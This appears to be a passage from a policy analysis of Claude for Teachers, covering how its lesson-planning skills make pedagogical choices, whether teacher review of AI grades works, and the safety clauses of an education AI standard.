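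The case is harder if the teacher compares the list with what they know of the class and moves four students. The grading item permits AI grading with human review but the placement item does not mention review, which suggests that review does not make AI placement permissible. However, the discipline item covers "decisions or recommendations" while the placement item covers only decisions, which suggests that Claude may propose groups for a teacher to change. Allowing proposals seems the better reading, because a decision the teacher really makes is hard to call automated.

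It is also unclear how long a group must last to count as placement. Course selection and special education referrals, the other two examples of placement, can shape a student's schooling for years, while a reading group may last two weeks. The drafters may have had only long-term tracking in mind, but elementary teachers also commonly use the term "ability grouping" for small groups within a class, and nothing in the list excludes those groups.

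When a teacher asks Claude to rewrite one article for three reading levels, which is what the differentiation skill is for, Claude makes choices about the text, but the teacher still decides which student reads which version. As with drafting a lesson, only the opening rule applies.

But one request can combine the two tasks. If the teacher uploads the 24 scores and asks for the right version of the article for each student, Claude has to assign every student to a level before it can answer. The teacher may see the finished handouts and never notice that Claude has grouped the class. It is safer to ask for the three versions first and match them to students separately.

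### Drafting a special education referral

A special education referral asks a school to evaluate whether a student has a disability and needs special education. A teacher who has watched a student struggle with reading for months might decide to make a referral and ask Claude to turn a page of notes into a clear draft. The teacher has made the decision, and Claude is helping to write it up. The opening rule applies as it does to a lesson. The ban on automated placement probably does not apply, although it mentions special education referrals by name. The usage policy's exemption for internal drafting also suggests that this use is allowed.

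The answer changes if the teacher uploads data on the whole class and asks which students to refer. Claude would then be selecting students for a process that the Academy lists as part of placement. The inclusion of referrals also weakens the argument that AI may freely make proposals about placement, because a referral is itself a kind of recommendation. The teacher requests an evaluation, and other people later decide whether the student qualifies. The drafters therefore seem to have wanted educators to make the judgment at this early stage, before a formal decision about services. A teacher could still use Claude's list as one consideration among several, but the more the choice of student depends on it, the closer the referral comes to the prohibited use.

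The draft may also suggest a diagnosis. If the notes describe a student who leaves their seat often and loses their place when reading aloud, Claude might add that this is consistent with an attention disorder. That comes close to psychological assessment, which the Academy's list rules out even when a person reviews it. The usage policy requires assessments of mental health conditions to be reviewed by someone with training or experience in the field, which most classroom teachers do not have. The teacher can tell Claude to describe only what the teacher observed and delete any diagnosis it adds.

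Privacy also limits how the teacher can use Claude here. TCEA advises teachers not to upload behavior notes or information from an individualized education program (the plan for a student already in special education) unless the district has approved the platform and authorized that specific use. A district account alone does not show that the district has authorized teachers to use it for referrals. A detailed description of a student's difficulties may identify the student to anyone who knows the class, even if the teacher leaves out the name.

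## How Claude for Teachers drafts lessons and where the teacher chooses

Many of the choices in Claude's lesson on comparing fractions come from a database of academic standards or from instructions that Anthropic wrote with Learning Commons, rather than from the fourth-grade teacher's request. The teacher can rewrite any of it, but only after noticing that there was a choice.

### From request to draft

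New users say what they teach and where during a short setup, so Claude has some information about the class before the teacher's first prompt. Anthropic also suggests a lesson-planning prompt in which the teacher gives the grade, the subject and where the class is in the unit.

Claude loads a teaching skill in response to a teacher's request, so the teacher does not have to select one. According to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Plan Creation*, Claude loads the planning skill when a teacher asks for a "math lesson plan" or just mentions having to teach photosynthesis tomorrow. The July version of that page, Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Planning*, excluded requests that were only for grading, a quiz or a rubric, so a teacher who asks Claude to score 30 essays probably does not benefit from the skill's rules.

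For a math lesson, Claude next reads a file of instructions on teaching math, which covers methods, lesson structures for different grades and what to do with particular curricula. Learning Commons' *Core concepts* calls drafting without this file a "critical failure".

Claude then looks up the standard in Knowledge Graph, the Learning Commons database. The database contains standards, the smaller skills within them, the order in which students usually learn those skills (learning progressions) and common misconceptions. Learning Commons (2025) compared it to the data behind Google Maps, with a location for every skill and routes between them. For the fractions lesson, Claude would retrieve the exact wording of the state's standard, the earlier standard it builds on and common student mistakes. Learning Commons says the database does not receive or store student information.

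The skill also works without the database. Claude then relies on its general knowledge and discloses this in a footer. This could happen to every teacher in a district at once, since administrators start with no connectors switched on.

Claude can also draw on two published curricula, IM v.360 from Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd for science. If the teacher names or implies a supported curriculum, the skill aligns the lesson with it. For other curricula, the skill falls back on "general best practice", according to Learning Commons' *Introduction*, so a teacher whose school uses a different math program has to supply that program's approach.

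The sources are less clear about what Claude does when the teacher mentions no curriculum. Learning Commons describes curriculum alignment only for lessons where the teacher names or implies a curriculum, while Anthropic says Claude draws on widely used curricula whenever a teacher asks for a lesson. Both could be right if Claude borrows activities and descriptions of misconceptions from Illustrative Mathematics without following its lesson structure.

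The draft consists of a lesson plan, a student worksheet and a template for recording what students do during the lesson. The plan divides the lesson into timed phases and labels who does what in each. For every misconception, it should describe what the student does, the reasoning behind it and how the teacher can respond; a vague warning that "some students may struggle" is not acceptable.

The teacher can then edit the files or ask Claude for changes. Claude delivers the whole package in its first reply, which is convenient, but the teacher ends up reacting to a finished lesson instead of choosing between approaches. Learning Commons tests whether Claude asks for missing information before drafting, so a vague request should lead to a question, while a request with a grade and a topic may go straight to a draft.

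### The four teaching skills

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July with two skills, lesson planning and differentiation. Differentiation means adapting one lesson for students at different levels. Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Differentiation* cites the Tomlinson framework, a well-known approach to differentiation. It describes a plan for the teacher with three sets of materials, for students below, at and above grade level. All three sets keep the same academic standard, and students below grade level get more support rather than an easier task. All three include sentence frames, vocabulary help and visual aids, so that using them does not single a student out.

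On 28 August Anthropic added lesson preparation and checks for understanding. The preparation skill helps a teacher prepare to teach an existing lesson, and its main product is a conversation. According to Learning Commons' *K-12 Lesson Prep*, Claude presents one small piece of student work, waits for the teacher to interpret it and only then offers its own interpretation. Learning Commons tests whether Claude follows this order and whether it avoids confirming a teacher's theories about named students. For example, if a teacher remarks that one boy never reads the question, Claude should not agree.

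A check for understanding is a set of one to three questions that shows a teacher what the class understands. Learning Commons' *K-12 Check for Understanding* skill drafts these checks, so far only for math. It bases the wrong answers on documented student errors and adds a guide to what each answer reveals and what to do next. The skill also bars Claude, in the files and in the chat, from describing students or their work as "weak", "behind" or "struggling". Claude should instead describe the error itself, such as treating a denominator as a number of parts without considering how big each part is.

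The preparation skill does the most to make the teacher think first. By contrast, a newer skill in Learning Commons' open collection checks an existing lesson against the standards the lesson cites and, according to Learning Commons' *Release notes*, returns it with every fix already made and a report explaining each one. A teacher who disagrees with a fix has to find it and undo it.

### Choices built into the draft

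The skills favor particular teaching methods, and some are easier to notice than others:

| Subject or task | What the skills favor | Where a teacher can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Math | A central task and discussion among students | The structure of the lesson |
| Science | Investigation of a phenomenon, with three kinds of learning target | Labels on the learning targets |
| Social studies | A compelling question, then work with sources that builds toward an argument | The order of the questions |
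| Reading, K-2 | No "three-cueing", which has students use context or pictures to work out a word | Only the public rubric, because the draft simply leaves it out |
| Differentiation | The same standard for all students, with different support | The three worksheets |

Many teachers would choose these methods themselves. But a math teacher who prefers to explain a procedure first and then have students practice it would be starting from someone else's lesson design. So would a science teacher in a state whose standards do not use the three dimensions of the Next Generation Science Standards, which are criteria in the science rubric.

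The plan includes notes explaining its choices. Learning Commons also wants the plan to identify which elements are "non-negotiable" and why, as a way to help teachers adapt the lesson. It is useful for a teacher to know, for example, that cutting the last task would leave out half of the standard. The notes are less helpful if they present a preference for group discussion as a requirement, especially to a new teacher who may not feel able to disagree.

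Learning Commons' reference pages do not describe what Claude should do when a teacher rejects one of these elements. A skill is a set of written instructions and does not technically prevent Claude from using another method, so Claude will probably follow a direct request for one, perhaps after objecting. The differentiation skill is a harder case because it has a rule about keeping the full standard. If a teacher decides that a student who missed most of third grade needs third-grade fractions before attempting the fourth-grade task, that conflicts with the rule, and the teacher may do better to ask for a separate third-grade lesson.

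Claude makes some choices itself. In Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, Benjamin Riley described asking it for a lesson on the Civil Rights Movement, then asking how to teach that lesson in a Republican-leaning state where many students' parents support Donald Trump. In its displayed reasoning, Claude separated the history from "contemporary political issues". Riley objected that keeping the past apart from the present is itself a choice about what to teach.

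He is right that it is a choice, and it matters more in this lesson than the worksheet's format. But Riley's prompt raised the parents' politics, so the test does not show how Claude would treat the topic otherwise. A teacher who wants students to compare the movement with current voting disputes can ask for that directly, but may never realize that Claude left the comparison out without reading its reasoning.

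### What a district can set for everyone

A teacher who disagrees with a default can edit the draft, but a district has less precise tools. According to Anthropic's August announcement, administrators can set policies and control access by role, but the announcement does not mention a setting that fixes one curriculum or teaching method for all staff. A district could switch off the Learning Commons connection, but this would remove the standards lookup without putting the district's own curriculum in its place.

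A district could also rewrite the skills. *Anthropic Quietly Drops 2 Teacher-Focused SKILLs* (Li, 2026) describes Anthropic's public repository, k12-teacher-skills, which launched with the full source code for the planning and differentiation skills. Learning Commons keeps its own open repository with the instructions, subject files and scoring rubrics. Its *Skills that bring expert pedagogy into AI systems* invites developers to copy the skills and add their own pedagogical choices. This is mainly useful to software companies, though a large district with technical staff could adapt the math instructions to its own program.

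Most districts will find it simpler to tell teachers which curriculum to name in their requests. Teachers then still control each lesson within the software, although the district, as their employer, can require them to use the curriculum.

The connectors add choices made by other companies. At launch Anthropic listed nine education services that teachers can use through Claude:

- **Practice and diagnosis:** ASSISTments generates automatically scored math problems, and Eedi writes questions designed to reveal how students are thinking.
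- **Classroom materials:** Brisk Teaching, Canva Education, Coteach, Diffit and MagicSchool create or adapt lessons, activities and diagrams.
- **Information about teaching:** Snorkl reports on classes and student progress, and TeachFX gives teachers feedback based on recorded classroom talk.

Drew Bent of Anthropic told the podcast Edtech Insiders that most of the connectors are optional and that teachers sign in with accounts they already have. He gave the example of a teacher who creates a Brisk assignment through Claude and shares it with a class in Brisk. The skills' rules may not apply to material that another service generates. If Diffit adapts the fractions worksheet, for instance, Diffit's methods determine whether the task stays at grade level.

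### How the makers tested the skills

Anthropic announced a technical write-up of the evaluation alongside the July launch. Learning Commons has published a detailed description of the method. Its testers generate lesson materials and have a language model judge them against a list of criteria, each of which the draft either passes or fails. The criteria fall into four groups:

- **Pedagogy:** whether the lesson follows the standard, connects to earlier and later learning, and anticipates where students will have difficulty.
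- **Rigor:** whether the work stays at grade level and at least one task asks students to explain or evaluate their thinking.
- **Output and formatting:** whether a teacher can use the files in class and adapt them.
- **Model scaffolding:** whether Claude asks for missing information and offers useful next steps.

One pedagogy criterion requires the lesson plan to include the full wording of the academic standard, so a plan that gives only a code or a paraphrase fails. The testers compare results with a fixed baseline to see whether a change to the skill improves one thing but damages another.

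The description does not report any scores, how many lessons the testers generated, or how often the model's judgments matched those of experienced teachers. Learning Commons has published the rubrics and plans to release the full testing system later. Teachers contributed to the skills, and Anthropic names Prospect Schools in Brooklyn among those whose early feedback helped refine them, but feedback during development cannot show how good the finished lessons are.

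Using a language model as the judge makes sense for criteria it can check reliably, such as whether a plan quotes a standard in full. Whether a lesson anticipates the right difficulties is harder to judge. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared ratings by 16 leading language models with expert ratings of transcripts from primary school math classrooms. The models' knowledge of teaching concepts did not reliably help them recognize what mattered for students' learning, and models could agree confidently with one another while missing it. This result does not invalidate the Learning Commons tests, because rating a real lesson from a transcript is a different task from checking a lesson plan. But it is a good reason to include teachers' ratings alongside the model's on the less mechanical criteria.

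The rubrics also judge lessons by their makers' idea of good teaching. A direct-instruction lesson could teach fractions well and still lose points for too little student discussion. Bent acknowledged this on the podcast. He presented the public rubrics as Anthropic and Learning Commons' definition of good pedagogy and invited people to disagree and suggest changes through GitHub, a site for sharing code. Few classroom teachers use GitHub, so most suggestions will probably come from developers.

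Anthropic is also piloting an evaluation of Claude for Teachers in Detroit's public schools, which will study the product's effect on teachers' wellbeing and practice. The results should be more informative than rubric scores about whether it helps teachers. Anthropic has not listed student learning among the outcomes.

### Whether the link to standards matters

Dylan Kane, a middle school math teacher in Leadville, Colorado, doubts that teachers gain much from a tool connected to state standards. He told Langreo that it matters far more to know how a standard builds on the previous year's work, where it leads and how to break it into manageable pieces. In his experience, models such as Claude are already fairly good at this when a teacher prompts them well, but mediocre when asked for a generic lesson tied to a standard. Kane had experimented a good deal with ordinary Claude and its rivals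 but had not tried Claude for Teachers. He also worried about newer teachers losing skills.

Sandra Liu Huang, the president of Learning Commons, replied that Knowledge Graph provides those connections between standards. Without it, she said, "AI is guessing on those connections versus knowing". On the podcast she gave the example of sixth-grade ratios, which build on fifth-grade work with the coordinate plane and lead to percentages in seventh grade.

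Huang and Kane value the same information but differ on whether a model needs a database to find it. Huang told Langreo that internal research by Learning Commons and Anthropic had found models more useful with the database, but she gave no figures. The database probably helps most when a teacher types a one-line prompt with no context, which is where Kane finds the models weakest. It may add little for a teacher who writes detailed prompts.

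Riley was more dismissive, describing the customization in his essay as a single ready-made prompt on top of ordinary Claude. This omits the skill and the standards lookup, which operate behind the prompt. But he also found the resulting Civil Rights lesson bland and likely to go wrong for all but the most expert teachers. His is one reader's judgment of one lesson, but it concerns what a teacher would actually receive. The rubrics were published without scores, so they can't provide such a judgment.

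He also saw no value in a database of all 50 states' standards, since a teacher needs only one state's. He warned that it could revive the political fight over the Common Core, the shared standards that many conservatives opposed. The first objection is weak because Claude retrieves the standard for the teacher's own state. The national coverage mostly helps companies that want to offer one product everywhere.

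Bent told the podcast that he hopes every education tool will use the Learning Commons connection, and that he does not want it to set Claude for Teachers apart. According to Learning Commons, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teachers now has access to the same database. The skills can also run on other companies' models. This could raise the quality of AI-generated lessons generally, but a teacher who dislikes the built-in approach could also switch products and find much the same one.

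### What the Standard requires of lessons

None of the Standard's ten principles sets requirements for what a lesson teaches or how well, so Anthropic could offer a poor curriculum, or favor one publisher's materials, without breaking a rule on pedagogy.

The independent study that Principle 8 requires could examine whether the supports in the differentiated worksheets help students with disabilities and English learners. The plain-language explanation that Principle 4 requires could identify the default curricula and teaching methods, but a company could also leave these out and describe the technology only in general terms.

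There is a good case for keeping pedagogy out of the contract. If the Academy and Anthropic had agreed on a correct way to teach fractions, they would have taken that decision away from teachers, which is what the AFT says it wants to prevent. But the contract could have required Anthropic to disclose its defaults and announce changes to them without taking the decision from teachers.

Principle 9 requires notice of significant new features, but a change to the instructions inside an existing skill may not count as one. In August Anthropic added a preparation step to the planning skill and announced it in a blog post. The change history on Learning Commons' page for that skill still lists only the July release. If the two organizations later allowed three-cueing in early reading lessons, the drafts that first-grade teachers receive could change without notice to their districts.

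## Whether reviewing AI output preserves a teacher's judgment

Teachers can correct Claude's mistakes only if they notice them, and the human review rule gives them the chance to notice without making it any easier. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily even when other information contradicts it, could affect the score a teacher approves today. De-skilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, could leave the same teacher less able to judge a score in five years.

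Dylan Kane, a Colorado math teacher, told Langreo that AI tools can help skilled teachers a bit but "risk de-skilling newer teachers". For first-year teachers, the danger is mainly that they will never build the skills.

There is little research on either problem in schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), a review of the field, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence, very few of them about American teachers. Most of the trials below took place in other countries, and none tested Claude for Teachers.

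### Time saved on lesson planning

The best evidence that AI helps teachers comes from a randomized trial in England of Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in schools, commissioned the trial, which involved 464 teachers in 108 schools, according to the EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, one group of teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds was asked to plan with Aila and the other was asked to avoid it, though both groups could use other AI tools.

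The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers in the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, compared with 3.3 hours in the other group. It gives this 49-minute saving a high security rating. Independent teachers who assessed the lesson resources found the Aila group's no worse.

A quarter is a surprisingly large saving from a tool that teachers used for only about 7 percent of their lessons in an average week. They may have kept Aila for the lessons that take longest to plan. But they also recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in, so their expectations may account for some of the difference. The Education Endowment Foundation's earlier *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?* also reported a saving, of 31 percent, in a trial of 259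 secondary teachers, half of whom used ChatGPT with a guide.

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025) reported that teachers in India who used the lesson-planning tool of that name saved about two hours a week, though the amount varied widely between teachers. The figure comes from comparing the same teachers before and after they started using the tool, without a control group. Some of the time saved was on paperwork, because teachers could use the AI's plans with minimal edits to meet administrative requirements.

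None of this shows how carefully the teachers checked the AI output. Many in the Aila trial adapted the materials before using them, and the Education Endowment Foundation warned that saving time does not necessarily improve planning.

*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. The teachers tended to hand over work that they could check against something outside the AI, such as a textbook or a rubric. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives. One teacher used AI to generate a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the prescribed textbook. He kept using AI for tests and checked each one against the book.

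Claude for Teachers makes part of the review easier by quoting the state standard in the plan, so a teacher can check the fractions lesson against it. The teacher has no such reference for judging whether the lesson presents the ideas in a sensible order, and must rely on knowledge of the subject and the class.

Unfamiliar topics are risky because a teacher is least likely to spot mistakes in them, yet teachers in the Aila trial found the tool particularly useful for these topics. One teacher Farooq and colleagues interviewed had tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support and failed both times. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook, and the teacher now reads the textbook before turning to AI.

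### Grading with a wrong suggestion

The most direct test of review is to give teachers a wrong score and see whether they fix it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always three points off. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

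| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh suggestions less when they thought the suggestions came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22 percent after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations; the raw averages differ by about 14 percent. Believing that a suggestion came from an AI made no statistically significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

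The label had a fairly modest effect. The errors that remained under both labels seem more important for a contract that relies on review. The teachers had the equivalent of an answer key, yet their marks were still, on average, well over a point away from the fair one. Some may have disagreed about how to turn four correct answers into a mark. The experiment also had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it cannot show how much of the error the suggestion caused. Because it was a short online survey about a fictional student, teachers may have taken less care than they would with their own class.

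Real essays would probably be harder to judge, because nobody gives the teacher a list of what is right and wrong in them. But a teacher who knows the student might be more careful, and the researchers acknowledge that ambiguity and time pressure could shift the results in either direction.

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups could be due to chance. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference, which is some evidence that automation bias isn't only a problem for new teachers. The teachers in the study showed this deference even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all.

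Effort also affects whether people correct AI errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Similarly, a teacher reviewing Claude's essay scores can keep a score with no work, but changing it means reading the essay, choosing another score and perhaps rewriting the comment.

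The kind of mistake AI makes could add to the problem. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that AI systems pull university essay marks toward the middle. An essay that a human marked at 75 out of 100 scored several points lower with every system, and an essay at 50 scored several points higher. If AI marks school essays the same way, the strongest writers would get marks that are too harsh. The Greek teachers were more inclined to leave that error alone when it came from an AI. An error of a few points in 100 is also much harder to notice than an error of three points in 10.

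Review can work well under better conditions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted before a student saw it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the messages with at most a tiny edit and changed or replaced the rest. Students who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors on every learning outcome measured.

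This is good evidence that AI drafts with human review can produce sound teaching. But the tutors were specialists whose task was to review, and they saw one short message at a time. The study compared reviewed AI tutoring with human tutoring rather than with unreviewed AI tutoring, so it is unclear how much the review contributed. Google was also testing its own model.

### How much grading educators hand over

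Anthropic's data on how people use Claude for this work covers only universities. The company analyzed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025, from accounts with higher-education email addresses, and sorted them by whether the user worked through the task with Claude or handed it over. About 7 percent of the conversations were about assessing students. Of the grading-related conversations, 48.9 percent leaned toward handing the task over, a share the company called "concerning". Users worked with Claude in 77.4 percent of conversations about teaching and creating classroom materials.

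The company also surveyed 22 faculty members at Northeastern University, who considered grading the task AI did worst. So some educators appear to delegate grading heavily even though others distrust the results. But the conversations end before the grade is final, so they don't show how carefully professors checked Claude's work. A professor who asked for 30 scores at once may have checked each of them afterward, and one who discussed an essay with Claude at length may have accepted its view without going back to the essay.

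A small pilot in American schools around Puget Sound is more reassuring. Teachers used an AI grading platform to write rubrics, give feedback and manage revisions, and *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that they "did not treat AI output as final". They valued the written comments even when they questioned the scores. They had volunteered, and not all completed the final survey, so they may have been more engaged than most teachers. Still, their preference for the comments over the scores supports a rule like the University of Sydney's, which keeps AI out of marks that count.

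### What the time for review allows

Suppose a teacher has four classes of 30 students and asks Claude to score one essay from each student. Reviewing the 120 essays would take the teacher 4 hours at two minutes each, or 20 hours at ten minutes each.

Spending either two minutes or ten on an essay could pass as human review. Most adults read around 250 words a minute, so two minutes is enough to read a 500-word essay once, but not to compare it with the rubric or question Claude's comment. The teacher will probably just check whether the score looks about right. With ten minutes, the teacher can form an independent view of the essay and then see whether Claude's score matches it.

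Ten minutes of review per essay removes most of the reason for using Claude. If a teacher needs 12 minutes to mark an essay without help, the full set takes 24 hours. Careful review saves 4 of those hours, and quick review saves 20. A school that expects AI to save its teachers 20 hours has in effect decided that they will review quickly, whatever its policy on human judgment.

Surveys suggest that teachers who save time with AI don't always work fewer hours. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reported a British poll in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had added to their work. Checking AI output may be part of the reason, though teachers may also spend the saved time on other tasks.

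Farooq and colleagues recommend that education departments count the time teachers spend checking AI output as part of their workload. They found that private schools in Punjab gave teachers more support for this work than government schools did. One government school teacher, with classes of 50 to 70, expected colleagues facing a backlog to stop considering whether AI was doing harm. American classes are usually smaller, but a teacher with 120 essays at the end of a grading period has a similar incentive. The Standard gives teachers no time for review, so districts would have to provide it.

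A teacher short of time can also mark each essay before looking at Claude's score, so that the score doesn't influence the first judgment, and then reread only the essays where the two marks differ. This takes longer than a quick skim, but the extra time goes to the essays where mistakes are most likely. Claude's lesson preparation skill already puts the teacher's interpretation first, which would be a sensible default for grading too.

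### Bias that one review cannot reveal

More time does not help a teacher catch an error that can't be seen in any single document. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, tested AI-generated behavior intervention plans, which set out how a school will respond to a student's behavior. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) explained that the researchers gave MagicSchool and Google's Gemini the same description of a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively, 50 times with names common among white students and 50 times with names common among Black students.

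The plans for the Black-coded names were more punitive overall. For "Annie", Gemini emphasized consistent, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, and for "Kareem", it mentioned no positive reinforcement.

A teacher who read only Kareem's plan would have had little reason to object, because clear expectations and replacement behaviors are ordinary advice. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the differences showed up only across a large sample. He told Education Week (2025) that such flaws may worry him more than obvious ones because they are harder to catch.

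Both companies said they could not reproduce the results, but Google turned off its shortcut for generating behavior strategies while it did more testing. The failure to reproduce the pattern leaves the size of the bias uncertain, but it doesn't show that the original test was wrong, because AI output varies from one run to the next and companies update their models often. The test did not include Claude, but any product could have this kind of bias, and a teacher reviewing one plan at a time would be unlikely to find it.

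MagicSchool tells users to leave out students' names, which removes the cue that the researchers varied. Following Anthropic's advice to use de-identified data has the same effect in Claude. A teacher's notes may still hint at a student's background by mentioning, for example, the language the family speaks at home. Finding any remaining bias requires tests across many outputs, which a company or a large district can run but a classroom teacher cannot. The Standard deals with fairness testing separately from human review.

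Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behavior plans, progress reports or individualized education programs, because those documents draw on information from many sources over a long time. It is more favorable about everyday uses, concluding that the tools can help teachers adapt materials faster than starting from scratch, especially when teachers begin with their own curriculum and supply context about their students.

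But its testers also found content that presented one side of an issue as fact, and they warned that new teachers may lack the experience to evaluate the output. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found similar problems in Gemini's version for schools, including subtle bias in lesson plans and grades that Gemini assigned without understanding the rubric. A teacher with the rubric at hand has a fair chance of catching a bad grade, but subtle bias in a lesson is harder to catch, for much the same reason as in the behavior plans.

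### Whether teachers lose skills

When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, it wrote that early evidence suggests AI tools for teachers can strengthen teaching and improve student outcomes. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper that Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released a month earlier, gives reason for caution. It reports a randomized trial in Turkey that gave some teachers at a chain of middle and high schools an AI support tool while the others taught as usual. According to Pedro's *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* (2026), the trial covered nearly 200 teachers in 14 schools and lasted one semester.

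Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Average exam results did not fall, but scores were very high in both groups, so a small change would be hard to detect. Among students of teachers who had been weaker before the trial, those whose teachers had the tool did worse on final exams.

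The teachers mostly used the tool to produce materials. The median conversation was two prompts long, which allowed little revision within the chat, though teachers could have edited the drafts elsewhere. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI "as a crutch". Another explanation Pedro reports is that lessons lose the teacher's voice, including the examples and humor that students respond to. Some teachers share this concern. UW News (2026) reported that 22 teachers interviewed by researchers in Aurora, Colorado, liked the lighter workload but worried that AI could weaken the social side of teaching.

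The results of the Turkish and English trials are compatible. The English assessors judged lesson resources, while the Turkish students judged the courses they took, and a lesson can be duller even if its worksheet is decent. The tools also differed. The Turkish tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model with detailed teaching instructions might do better.

Together, though, the trials suggest a problem for teachers who most need help. In England, newer and less confident teachers saved the most time with Aila, and in Turkey, the students of weaker teachers lost the most. New teachers and weak teachers are different groups, but both may find it harder to improve a draft. A school could reasonably encourage new teachers to use Claude for formatting and extra practice questions but ask them to plan the core of a lesson themselves.

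Kane's warning about de-skilling is plausible, and the Turkish results make it more so, but no trial here tested it directly. A drop in students' motivation after one semester could mean that teachers put less thought into their lessons that term, even if they could still plan as well as before. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to follow teachers for longer and then ask them to plan or grade without AI.

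### The Detroit evaluation

The Detroit pilot is the first study of Claude for Teachers itself. *AI giant Anthropic bringing new artificial intelligence for teachers to Detroit classrooms* (Klinefelter, 2026) reported the pilot in July, and Anthropic said in August that the evaluation of teachers' wellbeing and practice would run this fall. Anthropic has not published any results, and its announcements do not specify the number of teachers, the measures or whether there is a comparison group.

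Teachers' wellbeing is worth measuring because lesson planning is a common source of stress. But it could improve for the wrong reason, since a teacher who stops reading essays and accepts every score will have freer evenings and may well feel better. The results on practice could help identify the reason, provided they cover what teachers do with Claude's drafts and not just how often they use Claude.

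Without a comparison group, the pilot could not separate Claude's effect from everything else that changes during a school year. One fall is too short to detect de-skilling, and a study of wellbeing and practice would not show whether students learned more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a good result, so outside researchers should ideally have access to the data.

The pilot could still answer the most important question about human review, whether teachers catch the AI's mistakes, by including a test like the one in Greece. With the teachers' consent, researchers could slip a few wrong scores or flawed lesson plans into a practice session and count how many the teachers caught. One of the researchers behind the Greek study told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Detroit would be a good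 place for the test because teachers there are using the product that the Agreement covers.

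## Safety rules for what the AI says and how it relates to users

Teachers will miss some of Claude's mistakes even when they review its work, so Anthropic's own obligations to prevent harmful or misleading output matter. Modan reported in November that the Agreement requires AI products to include safeguards for schools. Most of these safeguards are in Principle 4, next to the human review rule. The National Academy for AI Instruction calls them "deployment conditions, not merely aspirational statements", but several only require a company to test or publish something and don't set a standard that its product must meet.

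### False content and ordinary errors

Under Principle 4, a company may not "intentionally design, deploy or maintain" an AI system that generates content the company knows is materially false or misleading. If Claude's answer key for the fractions lesson marks 3/8 as larger than 1/2, that is not a breach, because Anthropic did not design Claude to get the answer wrong and does not know what is in that answer key.

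The Standard excuses inaccurate answers only if the company maintains reasonable safeguards and takes appropriate corrective action when it learns of a significant problem. If hundreds of teachers reported that the planning skill kept teaching the same wrong rule for comparing fractions, and Anthropic did not fix the skill for a year, the company would struggle to rely on this exception. The best evidence of compliance would be a record of the errors teachers reported and how quickly Anthropic fixed them. The Standard requires a channel for reporting bias, accessibility failures and harm, but does not mention one for factual errors.

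Read literally, the clause could also cover useful classroom materials, such as the deliberately wrong answers that the check-for-understanding skill generates or a fake news article that a teacher wants students to debunk. It probably does not apply to wrong answers that the teacher's guide identifies as wrong, because they don't mislead anyone.

Anthropic already had broader aims for honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. In a summary, Anthropic says it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty." These standards apply to Claude's conduct, while the clause in Principle 4 concerns what the company knows and intends. The constitution probably does more to make an ordinary answer honest, but only the clause could give a district a claim for breach of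 contract.

### Companion-style features and emotional reliance

The Standard bans companion-style features for every user of a school customer's account, including teachers. A company may not offer features designed to simulate friendship, foster emotional attachment or dependency, encourage people to disclose sensitive information, or keep students engaged longer than the learning task requires. Only the last restriction is specific to students. The ban therefore covers more people than the ban on social companion chatbots that the AFT called for in May, which concerned children under 16.

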